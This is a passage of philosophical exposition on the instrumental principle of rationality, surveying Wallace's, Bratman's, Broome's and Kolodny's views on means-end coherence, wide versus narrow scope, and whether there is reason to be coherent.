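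He applies this to a lecturer who intends to be on campus for a class at eleven. The lecturer believes that he can get there only if he leaves by car by 10:30, and that he will leave only if he intends to. Suppose it is now 10:30 and he is reading the newspaper, with no intention of getting up.

1. He intends to be in class at eleven, so he believes that it is possible for him to be there.
2. He believes that this is possible only if he now intends to set out.
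3. He does not intend to set out, and since he has some minimal awareness of his own mind, he believes that he does not.
4. The beliefs in steps 2 and 3 imply that he cannot be there at eleven, which contradicts the belief in step 1.

He can remove the contradiction by giving up the class, deciding to leave, or finding another way to get there. None of these requires him to think that the class is worth teaching.

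Wallace uses "possible" to mean possible given what the lecturer takes for granted. A helicopter could land at 10:50 and take him to campus, but he has no reason to expect one. He could steal his neighbour's car, but he doesn't consider this because he thinks theft is wrong. Wallace can therefore apply the principle to everyday cases, in which hardly any means is strictly indispensable. The time also matters, since at ten o'clock the lecturer could consistently believe that he can get to class and that he doesn't yet intend to leave. He would still have half an hour to form the intention. This is the right result, as it was for the doctoral student and her paperwork.

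John Broome and another reader of the paper questioned whether rules about belief can require an intention, since they seem to require only that the lecturer believe he intends to leave. If he wishfully believes this while he goes on reading, his beliefs are consistent, but he still doesn't intend to go. Wallace replies that we normally know what we intend, and that a sincere and lasting belief that we intend something will begin to shape our deliberation as an intention does. If the lecturer sincerely believes he is about to leave, he will put down the newspaper and look for his keys, and it will be hard to deny that he intends to go. So the only rational way for him to believe he intends to leave is to intend it. Wallace doubts that an intention could be wholly unconscious, but if someone did have an unconscious intention to avenge a childhood slight, he would not seem irrational for neglecting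 the means.

This reply shows that the wishful lecturer would be a rare case, but it doesn't convincingly explain what is wrong with him. We would tell him to get up, not that he has a mistaken opinion about himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty for another belief-based account, which seems to affect Wallace's too. When our beliefs conflict, we normally keep those for which we have the best evidence. The lecturer has excellent evidence that he doesn't intend to leave, since he knows his own mind. If he only had to make his beliefs consistent, he should conclude that he will miss the class. Yet he could also resolve his incoherence by getting up, and no weighing of evidence would lead him to do that.

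Wallace notes that when people fail to take a means they believe necessary, we tend to doubt that they are really committed to the end. His account explains this, because it is hard to hold openly contradictory beliefs. Now suppose Howard leaves the clinic knowing that he will never go back and so will be dead by fifty. On Wallace's premise, he no longer intends to live past fifty, because he no longer believes that he can. He is then weak-willed, since he still thinks it would be better to have the injections, but he is not means-end incoherent. This seems a fair description of Howard, but it means that the instrumental principle explains less of what is wrong with him than Korsgaard thought.

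Wallace doesn't claim his account covers everything we call instrumental rationality. Someone who has to write a paper for a summer conference may not strictly need to start tomorrow, but starting then might be a good idea, and going to a film instead may fit badly with her other projects. Wallace thinks norms of this broader kind probably do apply only to ends a person endorses.

### Believing that one will succeed

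Gilbert Harman, and Kieran Setiya in a 2007 paper, start from a stronger premise. They defend versions of the view that someone who intends to do something believes he will do it. On this view, the lecturer believes that he will be in class at eleven, and that he will be there only if he now intends to set out. If he follows these beliefs through, he must either conclude that he now intends to set out or give one of them up. Setiya argues that it is irrational for the wishful lecturer to have a false belief about his own intentions. Critics reply that a false belief isn't usually irrational in itself, so Setiya has to show why this one is.

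Cognitivists trace the instrumental requirement to requirements on belief. According to a review of Michael Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they accept the requirement but deny that it is properly practical. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* goes further and treats all practical reasoning as a variety of theoretical reasoning.

Bratman, whose theory of planning influenced Wallace, objects that people can intend things without being confident they will do them. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride on "autopilot" and may go straight past. He doesn't believe he will stop, so his intention doesn't supply the belief that cognitivists need. But the instrumental principle still applies to him. If he thinks he can stop only if he now intends to turn left at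 the bridge, and he does not intend to turn, he is incoherent.

People can also be mistaken about their own intentions. A woman moves her shopping trip from Friday to Thursday, then temporarily forgets the change and believes she intends to go on Friday. She intends to go on Thursday but may not believe that she will. Wallace says that someone who has completely forgotten an intention no longer has it. This is a good answer if she never thinks of Thursday again, but it is too strict if she would remember as soon as someone mentioned the trip. Still, the man on the bicycle is a better counterexample, because he knows what he intends.

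Wallace's weaker premise does fit the man on the bicycle, who surely believes he can stop at the bookshop, but it may not fit everyone. A person who hasn't checked whether the shops are open on a holiday might intend to go shopping without any belief about whether he can. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who is certain he will break down under torture but is determined not to, and Richard Holton argues that such a man can intend something he doesn't regard as a live possibility. Wallace could reply that these people intend only to try.

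Wallace has more trouble with Bratman's other objection, which concerns conflicting intentions. It is irrational to intend to go to tonight's game and also intend not to go. This is easy to explain if intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, because the person would believe both that he will go and that he won't. On Wallace's premise, the person believes only that it is possible for him to go and possible for him not to go, and these beliefs are consistent. The problem can also arise over means and ends. Suppose that at ten o'clock the lecturer intends to teach at eleven and also intends to stay at home all morning. He is plainly irrational, but he can consistently believe that each of these things is possible.

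Cognitivists need a belief that everyone who intends an end has and that produces a contradiction whenever intentions conflict. Belief in success fails the first requirement, because the man on the bicycle intends his end without believing he will succeed. Belief that success is possible fails the second, so it is not enough to explain what is wrong with the lecturer at ten o'clock.

### Governing oneself

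Bratman looks for an explanation in what plans are for. He points out in Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* that we don't worry about inconsistent wishes, such as wishing to be a millionaire and also wishing not to spend much time earning money. But we rely on our plans. Once the lecturer plans to be on campus at eleven, he has to work out how to get there, he can't accept a dental appointment for the same time, and his students can expect a class. Since people have limited time and attention, they do better if they plan and if their plans fit together.

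This gives people a good reason to be planners, but it doesn't show that the lecturer has a reason to be coherent this morning, since a generally useful habit can fail to help on a given occasion. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, therefore adds that the norms of planning track conditions of self-governance. On his view, people govern themselves when their own practical standpoint guides their thought and action. If the lecturer intends to teach, believes that he must now intend to leave, and does not intend to leave, he has no clear stand on whether to go to work. So coherence is part of governing oneself, not just a useful aid to it.

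In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that we normally have a reason of self-governance to be coherent in the particular case. He takes the reason to govern ourselves to be intrinsic, like our reason to care for our children. The single cigarette was a difficulty for Korsgaard's appeal to agency because a smoker who is incoherent about smoking today is still an agent. Bratman avoids this difficulty because the smoker still fails to govern himself in that matter today. Bratman also only has to show that self-governance is worth having, not that nobody can avoid it.

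The proposal may apply too widely, though. A woman who can't decide whether to emigrate also has no clear stand on the question, but being torn may be sensible when there are good reasons on both sides. Harry Frankfurt regarded ambivalence as a disease of the will. Bratman doesn't need to go that far, but he must explain why the lecturer is irrational in a way that this woman isn't. He might say that the lecturer, unlike her, has settled the question by forming an intention.

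People who are clever in pursuing ends they don't think good raise a different problem. If the woman who wants rum has a standpoint, it favours going to bed. Finding the car keys would make her coherent but not self-governing, because she would be acting against her own judgment. A reason to have something is not always a reason to have part of it without the rest. Someone who won't be able to get any flour has no reason to buy eggs for a cake. So Bratman can explain why the woman should become coherent by going to bed, but not why there seems to be something right about her tracking down the rum. Wallace can, because her beliefs are consistent when she does so.

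Bratman's qualification "normally" also raises the question of whether means-end incoherence always violates some requirement. It seems to, however strong the reasons on the other side, even though a reason can be outweighed. A person who can't give up a bad end is an especially hard case, because he could become coherent only by taking the means to it.

### What remains of Korsgaard's argument

If Wallace is right, Korsgaard is wrong to say that anyone who wills an end needs a reason to pursue it beyond her desire for it. The woman wills to get the rum but may not think she has any such reason. Wallace grants that people must find something attractive about the ends they choose, but they can do so without thinking those ends worth pursuing. Unless willing an end requires thinking it worth pursuing, Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle depends on reasons for ends fails.

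Wallace leaves the rest of Korsgaard's account of willing largely intact. He agrees that willing an end differs from wanting it, that a person can stick to her choice against her desires, and that the instrumental principle applies to her because of her commitment. His concession about long-term plans also lets Korsgaard give a good explanation of why people seldom pursue ends for years if they see no point in them. Her claim that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone" is compatible with his view if it is about reasons to take means, since he denies that choosing an end supplies such reasons.

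Bratman defends something like a required end, though not the kind Korsgaard wanted. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he asks what it is to govern oneself over time as well as at a single moment. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he argues that people who can already do this are under some rational pressure to have it as an end, which would give them some reason not to drop their plans too easily. He doesn't think something's value is enough to create this pressure, because there are too many good things for anyone to pursue them all. This end would not bring morality with it, since a person could have it and still spend thirty years defrauding his customers.

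## Broome's wide-scope requirement

Wallace took from John Broome the view that the instrumental principle rules out a combination of attitudes but does not require any particular one. The argument for this view starts with what the principle would otherwise imply about people with terrible ends.

### A ruler and his rival

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If anyone who intends an end ought to intend whatever means he believes he must intend to reach it, then the ruler ought to intend the killing. But he plainly ought not to, however much he wants to stay in power.

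The argument uses modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Philosophers call this step detachment because it separates Q from its condition. Here Q is "he ought to intend to kill his rival". Once detached, it is an unconditional claim about what he ought to do. Bratman called such results bootstrapping, since the ruler would have justified the killing merely by deciding to stay in power. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees that this isn't credible. An end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and nobody can give himself a reason to pursue it just by adopting it.

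Saying that the ruler merely has some reason to intend the killing doesn't help much. Many people would deny even that. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, adds that the weaker claim doesn't explain what is wrong with incoherence. A woman at a fair intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes she must stand in line for it, but doesn't intend to stand in line. She has clearly gone wrong. Yet people constantly pass up things they have some reason to do, such as seeing a good film, and usually there is nothing wrong with that.

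*The Normativity of Rationality* describes the same problem for beliefs. It is irrational to believe something and its opposite. Suppose a shopkeeper believes that his shop makes a profit, although his accounts prove that it makes a loss. If believing in the profit meant that he ought not to believe in the loss, then he ought not to believe what his accounts prove. He would be wrong to hold both beliefs, but he should give up the belief in the profit.

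### Where the requirement goes in the sentence

Broome's solution depends on whether "requires" applies to the whole conditional or only to its second half. Let E stand for "the ruler intends to stay in power", B for "he believes that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival", and K for "he intends to kill his rival". R(…) means "rationality requires of him that …", the arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

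| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| In words | If he has the end and the belief, rationality requires him to intend the killing. | Rationality requires of him that, if he has the end and the belief, he intends the killing. |
| In symbols | (E ∧ B) → R(K) | R((E ∧ B) → K) |
| Does R(K) follow from E and B? | Yes, by modus ponens | No |
| How he can comply when he has the end and the belief | Only by intending the killing | By intending the killing, giving up the end or giving up the belief |

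In the wide form, the conditional is inside the requirement. The conditional is false only when E and B are true and K is false, so the wide form amounts to R(not (E ∧ B ∧ not K)), which means that rationality requires the ruler not to have the end and the belief without the intention to kill. He violates this requirement if he intends to keep power, believes that keeping it depends on the murder, and doesn't intend the murder. He can comply without intending the murder by giving up the end of keeping power.

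Rippon uses an example about a cat to show why detachment fails here. Necessarily, if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. The cat is on the mat, but it doesn't follow that something is necessarily on the mat, because the cat might have been in the garden.

Everyday English can hide the difference between narrow and wide scope. *Requirements* (Broome, 2007) gives the example "If you jump from a plane, your survival requires you to have a parachute". The sentence sounds narrow-scope, but read literally it is false, even of someone who has jumped. Nobody has to have a parachute to survive, since one can stay on the plane. Survival instead requires that one not jump without a parachute. The narrow version of the instrumental principle may sound natural for the same reason.

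The wide form can still help to show that someone has a reason to take a means, if he has a reason for the end. Rippon (2011), in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, imagines having good reason to look after his teeth, but giving up the idea in fright when he learns that it means going to the dentist. He is no longer incoherent, but he still has a reason to go, because his reason to look after his teeth remains and he can act on it without incoherence only by going. The ruler has no such reason for his end, so the same argument does not show that he has a reason to take the means.

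Broome is wary of turning this into a general rule about requirements. Suppose prudence requires a man to go to the office today, and also requires that if he goes, he wears his suit. The rule would imply that prudence requires him to wear his suit, even if he stays home in bed. Broome finds the rule unattractive and thinks that any such inference probably depends on the nature of prudence or morality, not on the meaning of "requires".

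### Normative requirements and reasons

In *Normative requirements*, Broome (1999) distinguished two relations that philosophers tend to confuse. A reason counts in favour of an act or an attitude, as nice weather counts in favour of a walk. A normative requirement connects one attitude with another. Intending an end can normatively require a person to intend the means without giving him any reason to do so.

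*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* explains the relation with the example of someone who wants to poison his wealthy aunt for her money and can do it with cyanide. It follows that he ought, if he wants to kill her, to give her cyanide, but it does not follow that if he wants to kill her, he ought to give her cyanide. The two claims differ mainly in the position of "ought", but only the second, together with the fact that he wants to kill her, implies that he ought to poison her.

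Broome thinks that normative requirements, not reasons, govern correct reasoning. The ruler, for example, can reason correctly from his ambition to the murder without having any reason to commit it. Rippon points out that Broome also recognised a less strict relation, which he called normative recommending. Someone can fail to do what is normatively recommended and still do everything he ought to do. Rippon calls this relation a wide-scope reason because he sees no good ground for restricting the word "reason" to single acts and attitudes.

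Broome's terminology has changed. He later spoke of "requirements of rationality" because "normative requirement" suggested an answer to a question he thought was still open. By 2007 he was using "normative requirement" for any requirement that constitutes a reason.

### What each clause is for

The phrase "necessary means" lets in some cases in which nobody is irrational. Broome's book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) contains a more careful version, which Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, reproduces. Applied to the ruler, it says that rationality requires of him that, if

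1. he now intends to stay in power,
2. he now believes that if he were not to kill his rival, he would lose power because of that, and
3. he now believes that if he himself did not now intend to kill his rival, he would not kill him because of that,

then he now intends to kill his rival.

The clause about intention excludes people who merely want an end. The next clause concerns what the ruler believes about the means, whether or not he is right. Killing a rival who is secretly plotting against him may be the only way for the ruler to stay in power, but he isn't irrational to spare the rival if he thinks the man is harmless. The words "because of that" exclude things that merely accompany the end. If the ruler loses power, his portrait will come down in every post office, but taking the portraits down would not cause him to lose power.

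The last condition says that the means must be up to the agent. In Broome's 2005 example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and must be awake at six to do so. She intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway, and she can rationally intend to catch her plane without intending to be awake then. In the 2013 version of the example, a traveller to Venice can count on the braying of his neighbour's donkey to wake him at six.

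Restricting the requirement to means that are actions would exclude waking up, which is something that happens to people, but Broome uses a case from Frances Kamm to show that this restriction is not enough. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine and believes that the necessary dose will kill the patient as a side effect. She also intends to admit someone new, but the hospital has no free beds and she can't move living patients out, so she believes that she can admit him only if she kills a patient. Killing is an action, and it is necessary for admitting the new patient, but she doesn't need to intend it because she believes that she will kill a patient anyway in relieving the pain.

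Every clause of the requirement must also refer to the same moment, because otherwise the requirement would cover ends that a person no longer has. The ruler must also recognize that his belief is about himself. If he lost his memory and read in a newspaper that the president would fall unless the president acted, it would not be irrational for him to do nothing, because he wouldn't know that he was the president.

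The requirement is also minimal, since it does not determine which of several possible means a person should intend. A ruler who could keep power by either exiling or killing his rival needs another principle to choose between the two. Broome thinks there is a principle that requires people to intend what they believe to be the best means to their ends.

### Whether the requirement is normative

Broome's "requires" does not by itself imply that anyone has a reason. A requirement of law or convention, like the club rule that Foot described, may apply to someone who has no reason to comply. Broome counts a requirement as normative only if the requirement is itself a reason to comply. *Reasons and rationality* defines a normative reason as something that explains, or helps to explain, why a person ought to do something. So the requirement on the ruler is normative only if it helps to explain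 what he ought to do.

Broome used to say that people ought to intend the means they believe necessary, but in 2005 he called that claim careless and said he was agnostic about it. He agreed with Joseph Raz that people have reason to be rational agents because of the good things rational agents can achieve, but also that this doesn't give them a reason to meet each requirement of rationality on every occasion.

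In *Is rationality normative?*, Broome (2007) looked for an argument that rationality is normative and found none that satisfied him. He rejected the idea that rationality gets its normativity from helping people achieve what they ought to achieve. The ruler, for example, would be coherent if he intended the murder, but his coherence need not help him achieve anything he ought to. Broome also rejected the idea that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* he says that he believes rationality is normative but cannot demonstrate it, and he makes none of the book's arguments depend on this claim.

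*The Normativity of Rationality* questions whether there could be rational requirements that give nobody a reason. Law and convention are poor models, because a parliament can repeal a tax but nobody can repeal the requirement not to contradict oneself. Moral and prudential requirements seem more like rational ones, but perhaps they exist only because of reasons. Being morally required to keep a promise may just mean that the moral reasons favour keeping it. If rational requirements were like that, they couldn't exist without reasons. Broome's comparison with law allows for a requirement that isn't normative, but doesn't explain what makes coherence a requirement.

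One explanation would rely on a second sense of "requires" that Broome distinguishes. Survival requires eating in the sense that nobody survives without eating. Likewise, rationality may require coherence simply because nobody incoherent is fully rational. This is true, but it gives the ruler a reason to be coherent only if he already has a reason to be fully rational. Broome is mainly concerned with the other sense, in which rationality, like the law, is a source of requirements.

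### Ends that one cannot give up

The ruler has an acceptable way to be coherent only if he can give up his end. Kieran Setiya, drawing on Patricia Greenspan, considers a smoker who intends to smoke, believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so, and is psychologically incapable of giving up either the intention or the belief. He can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If someone ought to do a thing and there is only one way to do it, it seems that he ought to do it that way. For example, a man who ought to attend a funeral and can get there only on the six o'clock train ought to take that train. So if people ought to be coherent, the smoker ought to intend to buy cigarettes, and a ruler who can't give up his end of keeping power ought to intend to kill.

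This objection starts from the wide form and reaches the conclusion that the wide form was supposed to avoid, so it doesn't confuse the two forms. Greenspan's own answer is that nobody's intentions are unchangeable in this way. Way doubts this, and imagines an intervener who wants a man to intend to smoke and who will alter the man's mind if he is about to give up that intention. Such cases may never occur, but a requirement that holds necessarily has to hold in them too.

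Bratman traces the reason to be coherent to a reason to govern oneself. He replies that someone who can't revise an end can't govern himself in that matter, so he has no reason to be coherent that could pass on to the means. John Brunero objects that a person may not know that his end is fixed. Suppose the ruler reflects carefully on whether to kill his rival and decides that he will, unaware that he could never have given up power. He seems to govern himself in deciding this, so on Bratman's view he has a reason to be coherent, which again supports the murder. Bratman also accepts that the ruler is rationally required to be coherent even when he has no reason to be, which brings Bratman's view close to Broome's.

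Broome can avoid the conclusion if he doesn't claim that people ought to be coherent, since the principle about the train applies only to what people ought to do. Way thinks this is too easy, because rationality must have some connection with reasons. On his view, an attitude's rationality depends on whether the person's beliefs, if true, would give the person good enough reason for it. So when a coherent person's relevant beliefs are true, there should be some reason for that person to be coherent.

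Way's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for having an attitude. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin. The money is what Way calls a state-given reason for the intention, because it comes from the benefits of having the intention. The illness the toxin would cause is what he calls an object-given reason against the intention, because it comes from what the person would be intending to do. Only object-given reasons seem to bear on whether an intention is rational, since nobody is irrational for being unable to form an intention just to win a prize.

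State-given reasons pass from ends to means, but object-given reasons don't. If an attitude would be beneficial, so would anything that leads one to have it, which is why state-given reasons pass to the means. In Way's example, Harry has good reason to give money to charity, and so to intend to give it, but he can't intend this unless he also intends to tell his colleagues about it. It doesn't follow that he has any reason to tell them, since he would do so only after donating, when it would just annoy them. The benefits of intending to tell them may give him a state-given reason for that intention, but nothing about telling them gives him an object-given reason for it.

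Way argues that the reason against incoherence is object-given, because it is just the fact that the means is necessary. The woman at the fair shouldn't intend to ride without intending to stand in line, because she can't ride without standing in line. Likewise, the smoker's reason to be coherent is that he can't smoke without buying cigarettes. Since this reason is object-given, it doesn't pass to the intention to buy them, even if he can't be coherent any other way.

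This is the most convincing reply to Setiya, because the case of Harry shows that the principle about the train fails for intentions regardless of the dispute over scope. Way's account of the reason itself is less secure. Object-given reasons for intentions usually come from reasons for acting, but nobody can ride without standing in line, so a reason against doing that seems unnecessary. Way answers with the example of a show that starts in an hour a thousand miles away. Nobody needs a reason not to see it, but the impossibility of seeing it is a good reason not to intend to. The example shows that an object-given reason need not come from a reason for acting, though intending what one knows to be impossible may be a clearer mistake than the ruler's.

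### Reasons to do one thing or another

Raz thinks he can reach the objectionable conclusion, that the ruler has a reason to intend to kill his rival, without supposing that any end is fixed. If the wide-scope requirement gives the ruler a reason, it is a reason either not to intend to stay in power or to intend to kill his rival (leaving aside the option of changing his belief). Raz holds that people have reason to do whatever would bring them into line with the reasons they have. Either course would do that, so the ruler has a reason for each, though not for both together.

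Broome points out that this argument never uses the fact that the ruler intends to stay in power, so if it worked, it would also work for people without that end. In Way's example, if hiring an assassin is necessary for killing the president, the argument would imply that everyone has a reason to intend to hire one, including people who wish the president well. It would also imply that everyone has a reason to intend to take their green books off the shelf, because they must do so to put them on the roof.

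Raz could say that these results count against the wide form, but Broome shows that the same inference fails where no question of coherence arises. You have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. You have a reason to eat lunch, but no reason at all to kill yourself.

Raz accepts that you have a reason to kill yourself. Schroeder suggests that such claims, even if true, sound false because people usually mention a reason only when it is weighty, and here other reasons vastly outweigh it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of the wide form could say the same about the ruler. He would have a reason to intend the killing, but one so weak that it would be odd to mention it. So Raz's principle is either false, as Broome thinks, or no great threat to the wide form. The smoker's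 case is harder to dismiss this way, because it concerns what he ought to do, not merely what he has some reason to do.

Rippon explains why Raz's inference is tempting. If the instructions on a ready meal tell you to microwave it for four minutes or bake it for thirty, you have a reason to do either, because "or" here offers a choice. But a reason to avoid a combination doesn't offer a choice of this kind. Suppose there is a reason to speak the language of whatever country you are in. This is a reason not to be in France without speaking French, or equivalently, a reason not to be in France or to speak French. If the "or" in that last phrase offered a choice, someone in England would have a reason to speak French and a reason to stay out of France, simply because there is a reason to speak the local language.

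Rippon concludes that there can be a reason to avoid a combination without any reason for either way of avoiding it. His diagnosis explains why it is so easy to think otherwise, but it doesn't fully answer Raz, whose principle about conforming to reasons doesn't depend on the word "or". Broome's lunch example does answer that principle.

### Whether the three ways out are equally good

The wide form treats the ruler's three ways of becoming coherent alike. Schroeder, Kolodny and others object that the three are not equally rational. It would be wishful thinking for the ruler to give up his belief about the rival merely because it was inconvenient. Giving up the end also looks more like escaping the instrumental principle than complying with it. In *Why be rational?* (2005), Kolodny denies that all rational requirements have wide scope. Brunero, who defends the wide form, denies that it is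 a problem for that form if the three responses are not equally rational.

Defenders usually reply that other principles explain the differences. Beliefs should follow evidence, so a ruler who persuades himself that his rival is harmless forms his belief badly, even though his attitudes now fit together. *The Normativity of Rationality* raises a worry about such replies. If the further principles direct the ruler to intend the killing, the original problem returns, and if they explain everything that is wrong with him, we no longer need the wide requirement. The principle about evidence seems to avoid both difficulties, because it doesn't direct him to intend the killing and it doesn't explain what is wrong with an incoherent ruler whose belief about his rival is well supported.

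Way's own version of the requirement leaves the belief outside its scope. For the ruler, it is B → R(E → K), which means that if he believes he must intend the killing to stay in power, rationality requires that, if he intends to stay in power, he intends the killing. If he has the belief, we can detach R(E → K), but that does no harm, because it is still a requirement on a combination of intentions. A ruler who gives up the belief doesn't comply with the requirement, since it no longer applies to him. Way counts this as a possible advantage, because some people find it implausible that anyone could satisfy the instrumental principle by giving up a belief.

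It is harder to find a difference between giving up the end and taking the means that holds in every case. If the man who refuses to exercise stops caring about his health, that does seem worse than going for a run. But the ruler should give up power, and it would be strange to prefer the murder because it complies more fully with the instrumental principle. Giving up the end meets the requirement, just as someone who stays on the plane meets the requirement not to jump without a parachute. The difference between the two men seems to depend on their ends, which the wide form leaves other principles to assess.

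Rippon gives a similar answer about someone who, like the man who quit Spanish, gives up each end when he learns what it requires. He thinks such a person often has good reason to pursue the ends he gives up, and so to take the means to them. Critics also ask whether the requirement concerns the state a person is in or how he gets out of it.

### Coherence without good ends

The wide form answers Korsgaard's claim that the instrumental principle needs other principles to support it. It differs from both versions she considered, since it starts neither from what someone is going to do nor from what he has reason to do. Because it is a requirement on combinations, it makes the ruler incoherent whether his end is good or bad, and whether or not he thinks it worth pursuing. Rippon concludes that someone can be irrational in this way without any reason passing from ends to means, and that rationality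 could conceivably be purely instrumental.

Korsgaard could reply that Broome's wide-scope requirement leaves unexplained much of what she wanted to explain. Howard can satisfy it by giving up his end of a long life, so it doesn't imply that he ought to have his injections. To show that he ought to have them, we would still need a reason for the long life itself, though a long life need not be a required end.

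Even the modest claim that incoherence is always a fault faces a further difficulty. If the ruler intends to keep power but can't bring himself to intend the killing, he is incoherent in the same way as the madman who won't press the button, and it is just as hard to say why his incoherence matters.

Way would say that his incoherence is a mistake because he can't keep power without the killing. That fact might be a reason, but Way's answer doesn't explain why it should count against the agent's state of mind when the end is worthless. *The Normativity of Rationality* considers a reply from Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood, who think it may be a mistake to look for a reason outside rationality. They compare this with H. A. Prichard's view that philosophers can't find reasons to be moral that would persuade an egoist, because those reasons belong to morality itself. Reasons to be coherent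 may likewise belong to rationality.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because it is usually easy to say what the moral reasons are. Someone who has promised a friend a postcard has a reason to send it, because not sending it would let the friend down. The ruler's incoherence lets nobody down, and saying that his attitudes don't fit together only describes the incoherence again.

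## Kolodny's narrow scope and his doubt that coherence is required

Niko Kolodny disagrees with Broome about the scope of rational requirements. In his 2005 paper he argued that some are narrow, so that a person who has one attitude must have, or give up, a particular other attitude, and can't comply by changing either one. This could bring back conclusions like the one about the ruler, who seemed to acquire a reason to kill his rival just by wanting to stay in power. Kolodny avoids them by denying that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. He later came to doubt that there is any requirement to be coherent.

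### Requirements on states and on processes

In a 2007 reply to Broome, Kolodny suggested that the two of them had been discussing different kinds of requirement. He suspected that Broome had in mind requirements on states, which concern the attitudes a person may have together at one time, while he himself had in mind requirements on processes, which concern how a person should move from his current attitudes to others.

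Kolodny thinks that if rational requirements govern states, the dispute over scope hardly matters. The ruler violates both the narrow and the wide requirement in exactly the same circumstances, when he has the end and the belief but not the intention to kill. The two requirements differ only when he gives up the end or the belief. He then satisfies the wide requirement, but the narrow one no longer applies to him, so he neither satisfies nor violates it. Kolodny thinks the dispute amounts to no more than this difference between satisfying a requirement and not violating it. He is right about violations, but if requirements gave people reasons, scope would still matter, because only the narrow form would give the ruler a reason to intend the killing.

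Broome had pointed out that narrow requirements can conflict. Suppose the ruler intends to stay in power and believes this depends on intending the murder, but also intends to keep a clear conscience and believes this depends on not intending it. On the narrow form, rationality requires him both to intend the murder and not to intend it. On the wide form there is no conflict, since he can give up one of his ends. Kolodny thought this supported his view that the debate about states was sterile, but he acknowledged that the same point could be used against narrow requirements on processes, and suggested a reply.

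Kolodny tests whether a requirement on processes is wide by asking whether someone with two conflicting attitudes can reason from the content of either one to giving up the other. Suppose a woman believes that she ought to see a doctor about a lump, but does not intend to go. She can reason from her belief to an intention to go. She can't reason from her lack of intention to giving up the belief, because "I'm not going, so I needn't" is only an excuse. If she gives up the belief after learning that the lump is harmless, she is reasoning from what she learned and not from her lack of intention. So the requirement is narrow, and she has to form the intention.

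Means and ends are a less clear case. The ruler can reason from his end and his belief to intending the murder. If he has firmly decided against murder, he can also reason correctly, "I won't kill him, so I shall have to give up power". If he has merely failed to form the intention, he has no thought about the murder to reason from. The test therefore seems to make the requirement wide for someone who has ruled out the means, and it may make it narrow for someone who has merely not yet intended them. Kolodny claimed only that some requirements on processes are narrow, which does not settle the scope of the instrumental principle. His claim is most convincing about people like the woman with the lump, who fail to act on their own judgment of what they ought to do.

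The narrow requirements he does defend create a problem if we always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Suppose an astrologer convinces a man that he ought to sell his house. If he doesn't intend to sell it, rationality requires him to form that intention. If that requirement gave him a reason, believing the astrologer would give him a reason to sell. Broome's answer about the ruler doesn't help, because the man can't satisfy the requirement by changing his mind instead. Kolodny concludes that there is no general reason to do as rationality requires.

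Philosophers still dispute whether we need requirements on processes at all. Suppose the man on the sofa is slowly working out that he had better go for a run. He doesn't yet intend to, so he is as incoherent as before, but he seems to deserve some credit. Fink argues that only requirements on processes can account for this. Schneider (2021) doubts it. If the man's thinking has already produced a new attitude, such as the belief that he should get up, then requirements on states can account for the improvement. If it has produced nothing new, Schneider finds it implausible to credit him merely for being in the middle of a process.

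### What reason there is to be coherent

Philosophers now use the title of Kolodny's 2005 paper, *Why be rational?*, as a name for the challenge he raised. Someone who thinks people ought to be coherent should be able to name the reason. That reason must apply on each occasion, and it must count against an incoherent combination of attitudes because it is incoherent, whatever the attitudes are. If the man on the sofa has a reason to get up because his heart is weak, that is a reason to exercise rather than a reason to be coherent, and he would have it even if he had never made health his end.

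People who tend to be coherent may get on better than people who don't, but that doesn't show that the man on the sofa has a reason to be coherent this evening. A reason to have a disposition isn't always a reason to act on it. Someone can have good reason to be in the habit of checking that the front door is locked, but no reason to check it on an evening when he has just watched his wife lock it.

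Kolodny also doubts that a tendency to coherence is beneficial. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, he attacks what he calls the "Myth of Formal Coherence", the idea that there are requirements on our beliefs and intentions just to be formally coherent. A tendency to coherence need not make people more likely to do what they have reason to do, because someone can become coherent by changing the wrong attitude as easily as by changing the right one. If the ruler had a strong tendency to coherence, he would either resign or have his rival killed, but the tendency would not make the better choice more likely. He might do less harm if he stayed incoherent and dithered for years.

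The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality raises the further difficulty that a reason to be coherent would have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once. Reasons for a belief usually show that it is likely to be true. Reasons for an intention concern what is good about the action, or how far it satisfies one's desires. It is hard to think of one consideration that could be a reason of both kinds.

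Bratman's proposal that coherence is part of governing oneself is one answer to the challenge of finding a reason to be coherent. Jonathan Way has tried to find such a reason in the effort that intending takes. Someone who intends to run a marathon keeps track of his training, looks out for races and turns down invitations for the weekend of the event, all of which is a waste if he has no intention of training. This waste is real, but in many cases it is tiny. A man who idly intends to repaint his shed but never means to buy paint loses almost nothing, yet he seems to break a requirement, not merely to ignore a small consideration that something else might outweigh. Daniel Fogal would give up the idea of a strict requirement. He suggests talking instead about the pressure that our attitudes put on one another, which comes in degrees.

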